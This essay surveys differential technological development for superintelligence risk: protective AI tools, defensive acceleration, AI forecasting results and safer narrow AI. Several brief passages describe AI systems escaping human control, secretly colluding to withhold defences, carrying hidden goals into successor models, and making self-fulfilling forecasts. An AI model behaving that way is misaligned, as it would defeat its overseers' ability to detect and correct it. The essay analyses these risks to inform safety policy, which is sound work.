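# Making superintelligence safer by building protective technologies and safer AI applications first

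## The idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technological development is a strategy for lowering the risks of new technology by influencing the order in which inventions arrive. Its supporters try to speed up protective technologies, which reduce the risks from other technologies, and delay dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) traces the term, though not the concept, to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nielsen adds that recent interest centres on a few advanced technologies, including synthetic biology and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

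People who expect such systems worry most about losing control of them. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend, including in situations unlike its training. If alignment fails, a superintelligence could pursue goals that nobody chose, and people might be unable to stop it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch, gave the example of chimpanzees, which live at the mercy of humans because humans have greater mental abilities, not greater strength. A superintelligence that follows instructions brings other dangers. Criminals or states could use it to attack computer networks or engineer pathogens, and a small group in control of the first superintelligence could use it to seize power and impose its values on everyone else.

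Ord also told Fitch that humanity has mostly learned by trial and error, and that it could not try again after a catastrophe that ended its prospects. Carmakers could add seat belts after decades of crashes, but protection against an uncontrolled superintelligence has to exist before anyone needs it, so the order in which the technologies arrive matters a great deal.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) surveyed the ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. His case for changing the order in which technologies arrive starts from the weakness of bans. He wrote that preventing the development of a potentially lucrative technology is probably impossible in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, at least if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals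 that destroy the ozone layer. But Bostrom was also considering nanotechnology, particularly microscopic machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, for which a single violation of a ban could be fatal.

Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps which one comes first. He therefore thought they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He wanted defences against nanotechnological weapons in place before many independent powers had the weapons, because a technology that many already share is extremely hard to contain. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted an advance that helps attack and defence equally as neutral, unless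 a responsible country makes it and so extends its lead over potential enemies.

The history of bans mostly supports his starting point. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviewed attempts to restrict products as varied as margarine and blinding lasers, and found none that was completely effective. Bans did best where the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where one authority made and enforced the decision. They did badly where small groups could work cheaply and out of sight. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed, largely because code is easy to copy and move.

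An older argument challenges Bostrom's claim that people can influence the sequence. In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the parts of technology are too intertwined for anyone to hold back only the harmful ones. He thought that efforts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. That is too short for a permanent ban, but it might be plenty for a strategy that only needs one technology to arrive before another.

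In the 2002 paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, which may surprise readers who know his later warnings about AI. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could help with the other dangers. It could advise on policy. It would also speed up all of nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. If, hypothetically, human engineers needed ten years to get from the replicators to the defences, a superintelligence working ten times as fast would need one. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that it would make it easier to copy human minds into computers, which some might prefer as a route to superintelligence.

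That conclusion assumes that other dangerous technologies will keep advancing while AI is delayed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the case where they don't. It separates state risks, which build up the longer humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which occur once, during a transition such as the arrival of superintelligence. If governments slowed AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together, they could postpone superintelligence without leaving humanity exposed to the other two. Even if they could slow only AI, an extra year might still lower the total risk, according to the paper, because AI is probably the largest single step risk. The paper does not extend this argument to a delay of centuries, since other dangerous inventions would arrive in the meantime.

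### If every technology arrives eventually

A more fatalistic objection is that if a technology is feasible, somebody will build it, so cutting its funding achieves nothing. Bostrom stated a version of this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage.

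If this is true, the protections arrive too, and the final list of inventions is the same whatever anyone does. But the years before the list is complete can go very differently, and Bostrom replied that it matters when a technology appears, who develops it and in what circumstances. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, and sees no strong reason why people had to invent them after they began long sea voyages. The opposite order would still have led to a world with both vaccines and ocean-going ships, but it would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

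Bostrom also remarked that scientists raise the futility objection when a government proposes to cut their funding but almost never when it proposes an increase, although the same logic would apply to both.

The same reasoning explains why supporters care more about order than about progress in general. In *On Progress and Prosperity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would happen, a hundred years sooner. Changing the order in which technologies arrive, however, can affect whether humanity survives.

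### From an argument about weapons to a principle of policy

Ord endorsed the strategy in his 2020 book *The Precipice* because speeding up protections may be feasible where preventing a risky technology is not. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How can we save the world?* (2021), he added that an earlier protection can help even if nobody slows the danger. His example was metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, including that of any virus or bacterium. With a mature version, a hospital could send off a sample from a patient with an unexplained illness for about £100. Ord said that if doctors in Wuhan had been able to do this, they would have learned within a day that they had an unknown virus whose closest known relative was the one that causes SARS. The same test would catch an engineered pathogen. Ord thought the idea was very general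 and that the real difficulty was finding cases where it applies. He suggested that technologies that gather information without acting on the world, such as sequencing and tools for understanding AI systems, may tend to be protective.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), two years after Ord's book, Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a general principle for research funders and regulators. Some technologies reduce the risks of others, so policymakers can reduce risk by changing when each arrives. In a forum post announcing the preprint, they distinguished several kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do. Defensive technologies reduce the harm from the dangerous technology without changing it. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk.

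Their precedent is low-emission energy. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, describes the history of solar power in his own chapter. Research costs were high and the electricity was uncompetitive, but governments and companies persisted, at first perhaps because they expected fossil fuels to run out and later because of pollution and climate change. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of total shipments. Ten doublings would reduce it to roughly a tenth, so the price reductions from early support build on each other.

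The precedent is encouraging about speeding technologies up, but it is an easier case because the harm from carbon dioxide builds up over decades. The 2022 working paper concludes that the approach can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology. That seems right for slow harm, but it is much less reassuring about a technology whose first serious misuse could be a catastrophe with no recovery. Sandbrink and colleagues later became slightly more modest about the scope of their proposal. A 2023 revision describes it as one way to generate policy options and not a substitute for broader governance, and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the old name.

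They attach two conditions to the idea, which are that someone can anticipate what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible.

Attempts to predict a technology's risks can fail badly. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell from the energy nuclear reactions release that it would be far more destructive than a conventional weapon. He expects prediction to be hardest for general-purpose technologies. AI is one,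 and people disagree about which of its capabilities count as protective.

Sandberg sees the best prospects for changing a technology's timing in neglected fields, and in simple protections that act directly on the problem and improve on something that already works. Delay is harder. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, warn that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one developer, or a few who coordinate, leads the field. Some critics doubt that anyone can change the order in which AI technologies arrive at all.

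Sandberg gives a reason to expect this lopsidedness. If twenty laboratories independently judge whether a project is too dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real effect. The same effect helps protective projects, because a single willing funder is enough to start one even when most other funders mistakenly say no.

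### Delaying, advancing and swapping

A timeline with invented dates shows how these interventions differ. Suppose that without any special effort, cheap tools for making a new pathogen would arrive in 2036, and a reliable defence against such pathogens in 2040. Suppose also that each year the tools exist without the defence, there is a 2% chance that somebody causes a catastrophic pandemic, and that the defence is fully effective as soon as it arrives.

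| What people do | Tools arrive | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 2036 | 2040 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Delay the tools by two years | 2038 | 2040 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Advance the defence by three years | 2036 | 2037 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Do both | 2038 | 2037 | 0 | 0% |
| Delay the tools, and the defence slips too | 2038 | 2042 | 4 | 7.8% |

Delaying the danger and advancing the protection each shorten the exposed period, and either can be worth doing even if it doesn't reverse the order. In this example, only doing both reverses the order and removes the exposure. The last row shows the risk of relying on delay alone. If the defence depends on the same laboratories or the same science as the tools, slowing the tools may also slow the defence. The tools would then arrive two years later, but the exposed period would be just as long.

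So the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of how fast to scale up a new technology. In the model, a harmful technology has some chance, at each moment, of becoming safe as people work on protections. The model assumes that this chance never rises, and may fall, as the technology grows in scale. Scaling up slowly then leaves more time for protective work and may also make that work easier.

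AI arrives as a series of advances rather than on a single date, so we need to compare how often advances come with how quickly people can make them safe. Let *a* be the typical time between consequential advances in AI, and *r* the time people need to assess an advance and put an adequate safeguard in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the possible mismatch as *a* < *r*. If a new advance came every four months and a response took a year, three would arrive before people had dealt with the first. Even then, according to the paper, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a developer may hold a system back until the safeguard is ready. The gap is certain to widen only if capability is growing faster than control.

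### What should come first, and where people disagree

Some people who want a safer order for AI development would build protective technologies first, so that the world is harder to harm by the time the most dangerous systems exist. Others would start with safer kinds of AI, such as narrow systems that do one kind of task, and put off general-purpose agents, which pursue goals on their own across many domains. Several AI developers hope to have advanced AI do much of the safety research and build the protections. Some people would first stop or slow development of the most capable systems, because every other plan needs time.

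They disagree on four questions. Can people advance protective capabilities without also advancing dangerous ones? If defenders get a capability some time before attackers or uncontrolled AI systems get an equivalent one, does that head start lead to actual protection? Do lessons from safer systems still apply to a superintelligence? Will competing companies and states keep to a safer order when breaking it would put them ahead?

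## The case for building protective technologies first

People who would build protective technologies first expect AI to be the main source of both new dangers and new defences in the coming years. Both will come from the same general progress, but at different times, and people can make a particular defence arrive sooner by working on it, which they can start doing without a treaty or a new law.

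Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes this case in detail. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world could prepare for advanced AI. The paper recommends that about 30% of the people working on existential risks (surveyed by Bostrom in 2002) focus now on AI applications that reduce those risks, and perhaps more than half once these tools matter a great deal.

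### What the tools would do

To deal with a danger, people have to see it coming, agree on what to do, and do it. Forethought has a group of tools for each step.

Tools for foresight and judgement include AI forecasters, fact-checkers and aids to moral reasoning. A forecaster is given a question with a definite answer, such as whether a freely downloadable AI model will pass a certain test of virology skill by next December. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system, built by the company Cassi AI, that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces a final probability. If the forecast were 70%, a health ministry could order masks and air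 filters a year before the danger arrived rather than a month after. If a forecaster had a good enough record, rivals who disagree about how soon a danger will come could also plan from the same forecast.

The second group helps people reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Suppose two countries would both prefer to limit the size of the AI systems they train, but neither will admit the other's inspectors to its data centres for fear of losing secrets. Forethought suggests that an AI system could do the inspecting. Engineers from both countries would first examine the system and agree on what it may report. It would then run inside the data centre, read the records of the chips' activity, and send out a single line stating whether the work was within the limit. The host would erase everything else. Each country could then keep to the limit without fearing that the other was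 cheating. The hardest part is probably the preparation, since each side has to be sure that nobody has tampered with the inspector or the records.

These tools could also do harm. Forethought warns that a small group could use better coordination to take power and keep it. Tools that let people make binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock in important choices before humanity is wise enough to make them.

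The remaining tools each address one risk. Some would automate AI safety research, others would improve computer security, and others would protect against pandemics. For example, someone building a virus from scratch usually needs to order pieces of DNA from a supplier. Screening software compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens. An attacker might disguise a sequence by altering it, but an AI model that predicts what the sequence does could flag it anyway. The supplier's staff would then check who the customer was and refuse the order if they found no good reason for it. Screening only works if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't.

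### How to bring a tool forward

When a tool arrives depends partly on how capable the latest AI models are, which a small group can't do much about. Forethought lists four other factors that people can work on.

One way to speed up protective AI applications is to collect training data and develop ways of grading a model's performance. People who want AI to help leaders avoid disastrous decisions could collect examples of past errors. People who want to automate research in some field could save the working notes and conversations that scientists usually throw away. A good test may be even more useful than good data. When a computer can score its own attempts, it can practise without human help, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. A published test also gives developers a target, so a prize for the best test might achieve more than collecting data directly.

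Developers can also improve a model's performance on a task through scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools and divides its task into steps. They can combine this with further training on the task. The next generation of models may make the improvement obsolete, but it can still be worthwhile if it comes at a critical time, or if the improved system produces data that helps train its successor.

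As AI systems do more of the research, progress on a problem will depend heavily on how much computing power is used for it. Supporters could therefore persuade company leaders and governments now to give certain protections high priority. A small team can't do this without their cooperation because it doesn't own the chips.

Finally, people can remove barriers to adoption. A tool may need a better interface, a trusted brand or stronger privacy before people will use it. In *Preparing for Launch*, a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Fist, Burga and Hwang give the example of software that runs critical infrastructure. They expect that AI will be able to rewrite this code securely, but that slow government purchasing will delay its use. Officials could fix the purchasing process before the technology is ready.

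In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange says people neglect this last step most. He describes researchers who announce that a new tool will transform vaccine development, although nobody has checked whether vaccine developers need it, whether it beats what they already use, or whether they can get it running in less than a month. He would give the intended users early prototypes and run randomised trials to measure how much the tool helps them.

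### What six months can change

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI tools for designing dangerous pathogens will be available in 26 months, and a system for detecting and blocking those pathogens in 30. Attackers would have the design tools for four months before anyone had the defence. If engineers finish the defence six months sooner, it will be ready in 24 months, two months before the design tools.

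But the people who need the defence also have to install it. If that takes three months, the defence starts working in month 27, one month too late. Without the engineers' work, it would have started in month 33, so they have still cut the exposed period from seven months to one.

Forethought emphasises that small speed-ups can reverse the order in which capabilities arrive, but the value of a reversal depends on the danger. If an attack is equally likely in every month without the defence, each exposed month removed reduces the risk by the same amount. Speeding up a defence by six months would then remove six exposed months if the defence was going to be two years late, but only four in the first version of the example. Reversing the order matters most when the harm would come at once, as it might with an AI system that tries to escape human control as soon as it can, or when a defence works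 only if it is already in place.

When AI is improving quickly, a few months can make a large difference to what a tool can do. A defence built on the latest models may work where one built on models from six months earlier would fail.

### Would the tools arrive anyway?

All of this assumes that the effort makes the technology arrive earlier than it otherwise would. The amount of time gained is called the counterfactual speed-up. If a company seeking profit would have finished the defence in the example in month 25 anyway, the engineers have gained one month, not six.

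Forethought accepts part of this objection. It finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades, and thinks the gain may be only weeks or months for fashionable or obviously profitable ones. But markets need time to respond, and money and talent are still flowing into AI because people haven't yet taken all the good opportunities. Forethought thinks a gain of many months or even years may be possible for applications that are hard to imagine or that few people would pay for.

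Often, few people will pay for protection against a catastrophe. If a company spends money to prevent a pandemic, everyone benefits, including those who paid nothing. Fist and colleagues make the same argument about the benefits of AI. For example, companies have little reason to investigate treatments that nobody can patent.

A related worry is that if charities fund a tool, companies may work on something else, leaving progress on the tool where it would have been anyway. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that this adjustment might take a year or two, which could be long enough for the funding to make a difference. Supporters can also choose work that will be slow to automate, such as experiments that have to wait for living things to grow, or build a demonstration that convinces companies to invest more.

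The tools that companies neglect are the best ones to speed up, but they may also be the hardest to get people to use, because they have few paying customers. Moulange notes that businesses are more likely to develop a tool until people actually use it, because customers pay only when it helps them.

The other objection is that new models will make the work obsolete, just as deep learning replaced earlier generations of translation software, along with much of the effort that had gone into them. Forethought replies that people should aim for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and prefer work that will outlast any particular model. A good dataset can help train many generations of AI, while scaffolding made for one model may be useless with the next.

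It is sometimes better to wait before building a protective technology. Formal verification, for example, uses mathematical proof to show that software does what its designers specified. In 2025, Fist and colleagues judged that verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that better AI could suddenly make it affordable. They recommended tracking AI's progress and preparing to deploy verification rapidly, instead of paying for the work too early.

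### Why supporters prefer speeding up to slowing down

Forethought includes slowing dangerous applications in its overall strategy, but expects more from speeding up protective ones. One practical reason is that preventing a breakthrough means stopping everyone, while a protective project needs only one willing group, as Sandberg's twenty laboratories illustrated. If some investors abandon a profitable idea, others can take their place.

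Speeding up beneficial applications also provokes less opposition than delaying other technologies. Many people are sincerely trying to advance the technologies that others would like to delay, and delay often has real downsides. Forethought argues that almost everyone can support faster progress on beneficial applications, even people with different priorities.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, offers some evidence for building protective technologies first. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that research on managing AI's risks is often in the mutual interest of competing companies and countries. They made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a separate priority because attempts to prevent harm at the source were leaving gaps. Their recommendations include AI tools that favour defenders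 in cybersecurity, faster repair of software flaws, and worldwide screening of DNA orders.

They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. So while supporters can build a tool without asking anyone, getting others to use it may require the agreements and laws they hoped to avoid.

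Some people object that useful AI tools will speed up AI development as a whole. Forethought expects this effect to be very small for tools such as automated negotiation, which have little to do with AI research.

### Deciding which protection to build

A protective technology can reduce harm and also allow people to use another technology that would otherwise be too dangerous. A capability that makes another safe to use is sometimes called a safety regulator. The term refers to a technology, not a government agency.

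At first, people could produce only electric sparks, with little control over them. Later they could bring electricity into homes, but it electrocuted some people and started fires. Insulation and fuses made those accidents much rarer. They serve as safety regulators for household electricity, and screening could serve as one for DNA synthesis, which has many good uses in medicine.

The idea suggests that people should use unlocked capabilities, meaning those that would do more good than harm. A capability that would do more harm than good stays locked until its safety regulators are built. People who want to use a locked capability should build its regulators first or work on something else. If a regulator is also dangerous, it needs its own regulator, which has to be built even earlier.

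The rule covers only the next step, so it would forbid a step that did temporary harm but led to something much better. A capability can also become locked again, for example if pathogen design improves until screening no longer detects the designed pathogens. The bigger difficulty is knowing which protective technologies to build. People learned what fuses and insulation had to do partly from fires and electric shocks but, as Ord warned, there is no second try after the worst catastrophes. Other people may also use the locked capability anyway before the protections are ready.

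It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Moulange considers AI protein design neutral, because the same methods can help design a vaccine or a more harmful pathogen. He argues that neutral tools aren't good enough in biology, where attackers already have most of the advantages. A pathogen spreads by itself, for example, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. But he thinks tools that show whether someone engineered a pathogen, and trace it to a region or laboratory, give attackers no advantage and could deter them. To tell protective tools from neutral ones in advance, he recommends questions from Jason Matheny, who formerly ran the US intelligence agencies' advanced research programme. Before starting a project, Matheny would ask how long it would take a rival state, or a terrorist group, to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it.

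### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the strategy a more political purpose in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. According to Fist and colleagues, Buterin feared disasters from new technology, but also feared that the response to them could destroy democratic values or concentrate power. Bostrom had suggested in 2019 that if destructive technologies became widely available, the only remedy might be ubiquitous surveillance or a single world power. Buterin proposed a broad research programme on defences that avoid centralised control, an approach that became known as defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

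In 2025 Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which unaligned AI systems take over the world. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) quotes him as preferring defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that hunt down the wolves. He also wanted people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, and he worried about plans that depend on building one dominant, well-behaved AI.

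Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, shares the last worry but replies that protection isn't always possible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because nobody can make everyone impossible to kill. He also notes that in one of the scenario's endings people never learn how to make AI loyal to anyone, so they couldn't build loyal personal AI either.

The researcher Abram Demski added that the most capable AI systems would be designing the defences. If those systems were secretly working together against humans, they could fail to produce the defences that would stop them. Tom Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of promising defences and being suspicious if the AI had missed a great one. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. These objections are serious when the attacker is a superintelligence already out of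 control, but much weaker when the attackers are human criminals using AI, or when people install the defences before such a system exists.

In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned the hope that defensive AI will stay ahead if AI improves gradually. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His example is a good argument against waiting for defences to appear on their own, but it doesn't show whether a deliberate effort would have succeeded.

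### The Institute for Progress programmes

Fist and colleagues accept Buterin's basic logic but give the leading role to the US government. One of their precedents is Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID vaccine programme, which they credit with producing an mRNA vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. They also support export controls on AI technology to keep the United States the main decision-maker, a goal in tension with Buterin's fear of a dominant power.

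IFP also gives more weight to benefits than the original idea of differential technology development, which Fist and colleagues criticise for considering only the risks of new technologies. They cite an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, could save about 3.6 million lives a year.

IFP is also more willing to restrict access. In cybersecurity, defenders can quickly deploy the same AI capabilities that attackers use, so faster defence may be enough. In parts of biology it probably isn't, because a bad pandemic could spread faster than people can distribute vaccines or install lamps that disinfect the air. In those areas, Fist and colleagues would also try to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They want to use what they call an adaptation buffer, the time between the first evidence of a new AI capability and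 its wide availability. After early signs that a model could help with biological weapons, for example, governments might stockpile protective equipment and test wastewater for new pathogens.

In August 2025, IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) put this into practice by proposing projects that markets wouldn't build fast enough. The collection grew to 16 proposals, seven of them about security. One of these, the Great Refactor, would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source code to remove a common class of security flaws.

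When IFP called for more proposals in January 2026, it reported that one earlier proposal, for funding large scientific teams, had inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation. Another had led to a philanthropic fund to buy technical documents from drug companies. The Great Refactor had attracted grants for its author to explore founding a nonprofit. The largest successes were therefore in accelerating science. Progress on protection was slower, perhaps because science has more established funders.

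The new call included air disinfection, which would suit Buterin well because it protects everyone in a room and gives nobody power over them. It also suggested a clearinghouse for signs of bioterrorism, which is much closer to hunting for attackers than to shielding everyone from them. AI companies, DNA suppliers and equipment sellers would report suspicious behaviour too minor on its own to justify calling the police, and staff would look for worrying combinations.

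By August 2026 IFP had moved beyond acceleration. It published 23 recommendations on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI. The recommendations include investment in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and a consortium to build tools for verifying what AI developers are doing. IFP also proposed thresholds for the riskiest automated research. Once a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, society's defences or useful applications. This would combine building protection first with a partial slowdown, because the resources for protective work would come from the dangerous work.

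### How good AI forecasting has become

Forecasting is one of the few tools on Forethought's list that researchers regularly test against the best humans. AI systems were clearly behind in the first half of 2025 but about level on tournament questions by late 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI bots and ten professional human forecasters. In spring 2026 both sides answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast, did the same for the professionals, and compared the two teams' accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season with a human team. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

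| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in each of the 2026 seasons is too small to distinguish from chance. The best individuals are still human, but their lead is shrinking too. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

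The Forecasting Research Institute runs a second comparison, ForecastBench. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute had listed the same problem among its own caveats. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence because both teams answered the same questions at the same time.

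For about half its questions, ForecastBench shows entrants a prediction market's price, or a similar crowd forecast, from ten days before their own forecasts are due. It scores them against the price on the due date, which they haven't seen and which is slightly more accurate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the market. After a correction for the many comparisons, no entry clearly beat the market, but Cassi AI's best system and the superforecasters came closest. An AI forecaster may therefore not add much where a good crowd forecast already exists.

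The forecasts that could protect people from dangerous AI mostly differ from the short-term questions Metaculus has asked, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March. Its spring questions all had answers within about five months. Forethought, by contrast, wants early warning of new technologies and their strategic consequences. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that leading models still struggled to write clear forecasting questions on complex topics. Nobody has yet shown that AI can match the best humans at deciding what to ask about a danger several years away.

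The contests also give some evidence about how to speed up AI forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that scaffolding puts AI forecasters about nine months ahead of the underlying models, though some people in the field think the lead is larger. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which use different models with the same basic prompt. One won in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. A nine-month lead would be more than enough to reverse the order in the example above. But start-ups are already competing to build these systems, so another project to improve AI forecasting would probably gain much less time than one on a tool with no market, such as treaty verification.

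## The case for safer kinds of AI first

Engineers could build most of the tools in the last section using several kinds of AI. A forecaster, for example, might be a program that takes a question and returns a probability, or a general-purpose agent that searches the internet, pays for data and contacts experts on its own. Some people think the kind of AI matters at least as much as which tools get built. They want society to get most of AI's benefits from less dangerous systems and to delay the most dangerous ones. This is a form of differential AI development, which applies differential technological development to particular AI capabilities, applications and designs.

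Much of what people want from AI, such as new medicines or better forecasts, may not need a system that pursues goals of its own. If so, people would lose little by delaying general-purpose agents, and they could use the time to prepare. They would also gain experience with powerful AI, though it is uncertain how much of it would apply to a superintelligence.

### What makes an application less risky

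A narrow scope lowers risk because a system that knows only about proteins lacks the knowledge to deceive its operators. Low autonomy also lowers risk, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest limiting the actions an AI system can take and how far ahead it can plan, so that it can't form complex and dangerous plans. People can recover from an application's mistakes if its effects are reversible, and they can catch mistakes before they take effect if they can check the output without trusting the system. An application is also less risky if it doesn't contribute to automated AI research, because even a harmless tool could bring more dangerous systems closer.

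These criteria give very different results for three applications.

| | Protein-structure predictor | Forecasting adviser | Autonomous AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One scientific task | Almost any subject | AI research and the programming it requires |
| Autonomy | None | Low: it gathers information and reports | High: it plans and runs its own experiments |
| Reversible effects? | Mostly | Depends on what people do with the advice | Not if a dangerous system escapes or spreads |
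| Checkable output? | Yes, in a laboratory | Often only after the event | Partly |
| Helps automate AI research? | Very little | Possibly, by predicting which experiments will work | Yes, that is its purpose |

A protein-structure predictor takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and estimates the shape the protein folds into. Biologists can check the estimate by measuring the real shape. The predictor does well on every criterion, but the criteria mostly concern accidents and loss of control. They don't address Moulange's worry that attackers can also use narrow biology tools.

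The forecasting adviser can't act, but its forecasts can change events. If it publicly gives a bank an 80% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Rewarding the adviser for accuracy might then train it to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it to predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. That removes the incentive, but the answer may be less useful to a regulator who needs to know what will actually happen.

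An autonomous AI researcher does badly on nearly every measure of safety. Its human colleagues could rerun an experiment to confirm that a new model scores higher on a test, but they would find it much harder to confirm that the model has no hidden goals. If that model did the next round of research, it could pass a fault on to its successors.

### Restricting only the most dangerous training

Plans for an international AI project usually put all of the most advanced AI development under the project's control. The philosopher William MacAskill objects that this would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. He proposed a narrower scope for the project in *International AI projects and differential AI development*, a note that Forethought published on 26 January 2026. MacAskill described the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications,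 and said he had no plans to continue the research.

Under his proposal, the international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that both use more than a certain number of arithmetic operations and aim to build AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. A company could still train a very large model for cancer screening.

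MacAskill considers AI research the most worrying capability because he expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of that research. Developers could go quickly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence that might not be. Other new technologies would also arrive too fast for people to respond well, and a developer could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage over its rivals.

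MacAskill offers two ways to implement the restriction, licensing and a simple ban. Under licensing, a company would need permission for any training run above the size threshold. It would get permission if it was trusted, accepted oversight and agreed not to try to improve the automation of AI research. Under the ban, companies wouldn't need permission, but it would be illegal to train a system above the threshold that meaningfully improved that automation. MacAskill thinks licensing is more restrictive and the ban is riskier. Licensing would let inspectors stop a run before it began, while under a ban alone the authorities might learn of a violation only once the system existed.

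A commenter on the note asked how to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. MacAskill answers that the law doesn't need a precise one, just as it can punish financial fraud without specifying every form of it. Very few companies could afford the large training runs involved, so the project could test models at intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the company. He also expects companies to have little reason to cheat, because they could make large profits from permitted AI and would face severe penalties if caught.

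The comparison with fraud is only partly reassuring, because a model trained to write ordinary software may become good at writing AI software even if nobody intended it. Inspectors would therefore have to test what a model can do as well as ask what its developers were trying to build.

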